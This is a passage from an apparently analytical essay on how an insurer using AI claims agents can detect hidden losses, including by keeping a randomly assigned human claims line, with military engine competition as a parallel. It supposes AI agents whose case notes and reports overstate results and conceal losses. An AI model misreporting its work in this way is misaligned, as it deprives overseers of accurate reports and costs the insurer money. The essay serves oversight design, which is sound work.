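The audits would also help when the data include only part of a loss. If half of a loss of 5 is missing from the data, the alarm still comes in month 16, before the deadline in month 24. But the insurer would stay, because it would see a total loss of 37.5, below the tolerated 37.9. The true total is 40, so it should leave.

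### If AI speeds up detection or rebuilding

AI could also improve the insurer's chances. A loss that affects only some claims is hard to detect in the monthly total. Suppose a loss of 2.5 falls entirely on vans, which make up a tenth of the business and a tenth of the variance. The standard deviation for vans alone is 5/√10, about 1.6, so the loss stands out much better. The insurer would have to watch ten such groups and set each group's alarm for 1,200 months to keep false alarms 120 months apart overall. The delay depends only on the logarithm of γ, so the higher setting adds little to it. The insurer would find the loss in about 5 months instead of 16, well before leaving stopped being worthwhile.

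An analyst might be able to check ten groups by hand, but an AI system could monitor every garage and every type of injury. Nobody would have to suspect the garages first, though the database would have to record them.

Stronger evidence shortens the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's result to detecting when a language model starts making things up. With 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word), one token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, while the insurer gets 0.5 from a month in which it loses 5. If one false alarm every 100 tokens is acceptable, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. That figure is calculated from a simplified model of the signal. It also depends on knowing what invented text looks like in those measurements, and the insurer may have few confirmed examples of the losses it most needs to find.

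The fraud data give some support to automated detection. In the ACFE's cases, frauds that automated monitoring caught had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 24 months for those discovered through the police. Part of that gap is probably due to differences in the kind of fraud, since the cases that reach the police first may be the ones that every internal check missed.

AI might also make it easier to leave, by helping to train new handlers or write the software that a human claims department needs. By the rule above, halving the switching cost adds one half-life to the time available, so a cost of 2.5 instead of 5 would give the insurer 48 months instead of 24. But new handlers who learn from the same model may also learn its errors in interpreting the policy, in which case the insurer would have paid to return to human handlers and still kept part of the loss.

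## What does keeping a parallel operation achieve?

The insurer can keep a parallel operation, in which people (or a different supplier) permanently handle a share of the claims alongside the AI agents. It then doesn't have to guess later what human handling is worth or rebuild a department from scratch.

A human line lets the insurer measure its fallback at this year's wages and repair prices. It also keeps a staff that the insurer can expand if it has to stop using the agents. These two purposes call for different designs. For a fair measurement, the insurer should assign claims at random to people much like those it would hire for a full department. To expand quickly, it needs people who can train others and who have seen enough rare and difficult claims to know what to teach. If it kept only its best adjusters and gave them the hardest claims, they would make excellent teachers, but their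 results would be a poor guide to how ordinary adjusters handle ordinary claims.

### How many claims does the measurement need?

In the running example, one unit a month is $100,000, or $10 on each of the insurer's 10,000 claims. Human handlers bring in $700 a claim, and perfectly faithful agents would bring in $1,000. Going back to the handlers makes sense once they outperform the agents by more than the switching cost of 5 units a month, or $50 a claim.

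Suppose that the value of a handled claim varies with a standard deviation σ of 50 in the same units ($500), and that the insurer wants to detect a gap d of 5. It accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a gap where none exists. It also wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of finding a gap of this size if there is one. With two equal lines, each needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)² ≈ 1,570 claims.

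The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. The factor of 2 is there because random variation affects both lines' averages. If the AI line is so large that its average is practically exact, the factor of 2 drops out and the human line needs about half as many claims.

| Gap to detect | Claims in each of two equal lines | Human claims beside a very large AI line | Cost of those human claims |
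|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 50 | $15,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 200 | $60,000 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 800 | $240,000 |
| 2.5 | 6,300 | 3,100 | $940,000 |

The last column includes an extra cost of $300 for each claim handled by a person, the difference between $1,000 and $700, which assumes the agents are faithful. If they lose 50 a month, sending a claim to a person saves the insurer $200.

As with random audits, the number of claims handled by people matters, not their share of the business. If one good measurement a year is enough, the insurer can spread the 800 claims over the year, at about 67 a month, which is work for two handlers. Both lines face the same hail and the same repair prices, so a bad year doesn't distort the comparison.

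Five such measurements cost 12 units, plus whatever the insurer pays for a manager and software. Suppose the agents lose 50 a month and the reports hide most of it. If the insurer learns this from the human line after a year and switches back, it gains 20 a month for the remaining 48 months, minus the 300 cost of switching, or 660 in total. At a cost of 12 units, the line pays for itself if the chance of such a loss is above about 2 percent.

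The cost is probably higher, because a standard deviation of $500 is optimistic. Payments range from a few hundred dollars to hundreds of thousands. If the insurer compared raw payouts and their standard deviation was $5,000, it would need a hundred times as many claims. It should instead have auditors estimate what each claim ought to have cost and compare the errors. But every AI claim in the comparison would then need an audit too, so a very large AI line would no longer be free. At $100 an audit, the cheapest design has about 1,200 human claims and 2,400 AI claims, and costs about 7 units a year. A chance of loss of only about 5 percent would still justify that cost.

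A gap close to 5 will remain hard to judge. With 800 human claims and a very large AI line, the margin of error is about 3.5 either way, so the insurer can't be confident that the true gap exceeds 5 unless the measured gap is at least 8.5.

### A line that can grow

Two handlers are enough to measure the fallback but too few to expand quickly into a department of 300. If each experienced handler can train three recruits in six months, a line of two grows to 8, 32, 128 and then 512 over two years. A line of 24 could reach 300 within one year.

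The extra 22 handlers would take about 730 claims a month, at a cost of roughly 2.2 units a month, or 132 over five years. In the earlier rebuilding example, a half-built department yielded 40 a month less than a finished one, so saving a year of rebuilding is worth 480. Purely as insurance, the larger line is worth its cost only if the chance of having to go back exceeds about one in four. Keeping the ability to return to the fallback quickly costs much more than measuring it.

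The same people can serve both purposes if the insurer keeps separate records. They could handle a random batch of claims for the measurement and spend the rest of their time on difficult files and teaching. The measurement should include only the random batch, and the insurer shouldn't count teaching hours against that batch.

### What spoils the comparison?

People on the human line may quietly use AI. Some will dislike working without it, as METR found when developers held back tasks from its experiment. If handlers let a chatbot built on the agents' model decide 30 percent of their claims, a true gap of 5 will appear as 3.5, and the insurer will need about 1,600 human claims to find it instead of 800. The handlers also lose practice, which makes the line a less reliable fallback. Blocking AI on office computers won't stop handlers from using it on their phones. To detect this, the insurer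 could include a few old claims on which the agents make an unusual mistake and see whether the handlers make the same one.

One of the two operations may also get the easier cases. *How Much to Make and How Much to Buy* (Puranam, Gulati and Bhattacharya, 2013) describes a study of trucking companies that use their own drivers for some loads and outside drivers for others of the same weight and distance. The companies keep the trips that begin and end at their own depots, which helps them avoid driving back empty. Anyone who compared profit per mile would mistake the benefit of these routes for better work by the companies' own drivers.

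To prevent this, the insurer should assign each claim by a random number when it arrives, before anyone has read it. It should also count the claim for the line that first received it, even if the other line finishes it, so that handlers can't improve their average by passing on the unpleasant files.

The comparison is worth little if the AI line supplies the outcomes. If the agents' case notes overstate their results by 20 and the handlers' notes are accurate, a gap of 20 in the handlers' favor disappears. An AI grader that shares the agents' mistakes would have a similar effect. The same human auditors should check both lines without knowing who handled which claim. They shouldn't see the case notes, because the prose may reveal which claims the agents handled.

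Some distortions don't appear in any outcome the insurer records. If the agents' letters drive policyholders away a year later, an audit of payments won't reveal it. Random assignment lets the insurer add an outcome afterwards. If someone thinks to check renewals, and the insurer has kept the list of which line received each claim, it can compare renewal rates next year and attribute a difference to the handling.

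A loss that affects both lines equally does not show up when they are compared, and the same is true of a comparison between insurers. Such a loss would occur if the agents led garages to raise prices for everyone, or if both lines followed the same error in the policy manual.

### Making and buying at once

Firms kept parallel operations long before AI agents existed. Business scholars call it tapered integration when a firm makes part of an input itself and buys the rest. Kathryn Harrigan documented cases in the 1980s, and Puranam and colleagues draw on her work and others' to describe two advantages. The firm can credibly threaten to take the work back from its supplier, and it knows from its own production what the work should cost. Early evidence was thin, and Harrigan (1984), in *Formulating Vertical Integration Strategies*, presented her framework as conjectures that still needed testing.

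Puranam and colleagues ask how much a firm should make and how much it should buy. In their model, each way of getting the input makes the other cheaper, through competition or shared knowledge. If D is the extra cost of doing all the work in-house and κ is the strength of this mutual benefit, then without limits on scale

benefit = κ × x × (1 − x), and the best in-house share is x = 1/2 − D/(2κ).

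For the insurer, D is 30 with faithful agents, so keeping any human line requires a κ above 30. When κ is 37.5, the best human share is 10 percent, which brings a benefit of about 3.4 a month at an extra cost of 3. The net gain is only about 0.4 a month, even with a fairly strong effect. The model also allows for reasons to run both operations that have nothing to do with mutual benefit, such as managers who can't cope with a larger department or unions that resist closing one.

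The formula fits the threat to take work back, which becomes more credible as the in-house share grows. It fits measurement less well, because the first 800 claims provide most of the information the insurer needs. A model in which the benefit grows steadily with volume will therefore underestimate the value of a small human line and overstate what a large one adds to measurement.

A firm can also benefit from making some of an input itself, even when buying it would cost less. Beladi and Mukherjee (2008), in *Strategic bi-sourcing*, show that in-house production can lower the outside supplier's price. But in *Make and Buy*, a later model, the buyer's option to produce in-house discourages independent suppliers from investing to cut their costs. A human line that handles one claim in a hundred is unlikely to discourage an AI company's investment much, but it would also put little pressure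 on the company's price.

A supplier sometimes wants its customers to have an alternative. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider a monopolist whose customers must spend money on setup before using a new product and fear that the price will rise once they have done so. If setup costs are large, the monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to later competition, because customers are then willing to buy. An AI company might similarly promise, before the insurer dismisses its handlers, to license its claims system to a competitor. That would protect the insurer against a price increase, which it would notice anyway, but not against a hidden loss, since the competitor would be running the same system.

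### Fighter engines from two makers

The US Air Force ran a parallel operation in the 1980s. Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine powered its F-15 and F-16 fighters, and the company had a reputation for leaving reliability problems unsolved and charging a lot for spare parts. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and in February 1984 it announced that it would buy from both companies. Pratt & Whitney had by then delivered more than 3,000 engines worth over $10 billion, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*.

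For the first year, the Air Force ordered its F-16 engines from General Electric and its F-15 engines from Pratt & Whitney. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that this split cost more than giving the whole order to either company. The Air Force expected to save money in later rounds and to get more responsive contractors. As insurance, it also wanted a larger production base for mobilization and protection against disruption. GAO considered the decision reasonable. The companies then competed for a share of each year's order, and from 1985 to 1990 one won 51 percent and the other 49, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*.

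It is still disputed whether this saved money. Sullivan (2007), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that in the first four years the Air Force saved nearly 30 percent on buying engines, about 16 percent on operating and supporting them, and about 21 percent over the engines' whole life. He compared actual costs with the program's own baseline estimate, so these figures are only as accurate as a forecast of what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a competitor.

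Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, tried to reconstruct those prices from the company's earlier ones. They couldn't directly compare prices before and after the competition, because Pratt & Whitney introduced a much improved engine just as it began. After adjusting for this and examining a second engine competition, they estimated savings of 11 to 18 percent on purchases, before subtracting the cost of keeping two suppliers. The journal concludes that it is hard to establish whether the Air Force saved the $3 billion it expected to over 20 years.

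Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) argues that the Air Force mainly wanted more reliable engines, rather than savings, and got them. But Woolsey and colleagues found that the competing engines, though better than the old F100, were no more reliable than two engines of the same period that had no competitor. Better testing methods may explain the improvement. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, point to the low technical risk of making small changes to existing engines. The most widely accepted benefit is responsiveness, since the Air Force obtained warranties and firmer prices that it hadn't been able to get before.

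The argument returned with the F-35. Three official studies used the same data to estimate how much competition would have to save to pay for a second engine. Sullivan estimated 10.3 to 12.3 percent, the Pentagon's cost analysts about 26 percent, and Woolsey and colleagues 40 percent if the companies competed only on purchases, or 18 percent if they also competed on support. Much of the difference comes from which costs they counted. Woolsey and colleagues put the extra cost at $8.8 billion, including $4.6 billion to operate and support two designs. Sullivan assumed no extra support costs and got $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion.

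An insurer that closes its human line will have the same difficulty. It can only compare its agents with a forecast of what people would have achieved, and anyone who dislikes the result can dispute the forecast. Keeping a small human line and assigning cases to it at random would have settled the comparison, which three studies failed to do for the Pentagon.

### Why a second AI supplier isn't enough

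A second AI supplier is an obvious alternative to a human line, and it protects well against some failures. If the first supplier goes bankrupt, suffers a long outage or doubles its price, the insurer can move its claims within days, as long as the second supplier has the capacity to take them.

Woolsey and colleagues count ten groundings of the Harrier jet because of engine trouble since 2000, the worst of which affected two-thirds of the fleet for up to a year. With two engine designs, a fault in one leaves part of the fleet flying. A second supplier doesn't give this protection if it builds the same design. In another competition in the 1980s, Pratt & Whitney built engines to General Electric's drawings, which put pressure on the price but would have reproduced any flaw in the design. Two AI suppliers that build on the same model likewise give the insurer little protection against that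 model's flaws, and even separate models often share mistakes.

A second supplier also doesn't show what working without AI would be worth. If the first supplier's agents deliver 50 a month and the second's deliver 55, the insurer learns that it would gain 5 by switching suppliers, but not that people would deliver 70. If both deliver 50, the insurer may even find the match reassuring.

Having two suppliers doesn't guarantee timely delivery or good quality either. Military Times' *US Air Force jet engine manufacturing plagued by ‘significant challenges’* (2026) reports that the Air Force is again looking for new fighter engines, and perhaps new makers, because of delays and poor quality. The Air Force's request covers engines for the F-16 and the latest F-15, the two aircraft families for which it once arranged the competition.

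### Who would pay for a human line?

A human line looks like waste as long as the agents do well. Competitors that drop theirs can charge slightly less, and an insurer that keeps its own has to explain the difference to its shareholders. This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on the size of the line. Two handlers cost the insurer about 0.2 units a month, or 0.05 percent of the claims it pays, and no competitor will win many customers by saving that much. The line of 24 handlers costs about 0.6 percent, which could matter in a business with thin margins.

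The larger line also benefits insurers that don't pay for it. In a crisis they can hire away its handlers by offering higher wages, and the insurer that trained them loses its head start. So even if the industry needs such capacity, each insurer has a reason to leave it to the others.

The second F-35 engine had a similar problem. From 2007 the Pentagon tried every year to cancel it and spend the money elsewhere. One general remarked that he could have 100 more Predator drones for the same money. Congress kept funding the engine until 2011. Its makers, General Electric and Rolls-Royce, then offered to continue at their own expense, but without a customer they gave up before the end of the year, with the engine almost 80 percent complete.

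Companies in the same industry can share the cost of a measurement more easily. If 20 insurers use the same system, each could give 40 random claims to human handlers and pool the results. That would provide the 800 claims needed to detect a gap of 5 that affects them all, at a cost of about $12,000 per insurer. Pooling would reveal this shared loss, which comparing the insurers with one another can't do, but it wouldn't reveal a loss specific to one insurer.

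For capacity, the most likely solution is a rule that binds everyone. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Electricity grid operators keep spare generating capacity ready in case a large power station fails, and customers pay for it through their bills. Because the whole market bears the cost, nobody gains an advantage by not keeping a reserve. An insurance regulator could require every insurer to have people handle a minimum share of its claims, or charge all of them for a shared training department.

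Such a rule would be harder to enforce than one about oil reserves, because an inspector can measure the oil in a tank and it will still burn next year. An insurer could meet a quota for human handlers by employing people who approve whatever the agents suggest and who would be of little use if the agents stopped. The regulator would have to test the reserve, for example by doubling the claims sent to a human-run line for a month without warning, cutting off the line's access to AI, and auditing what it paid.
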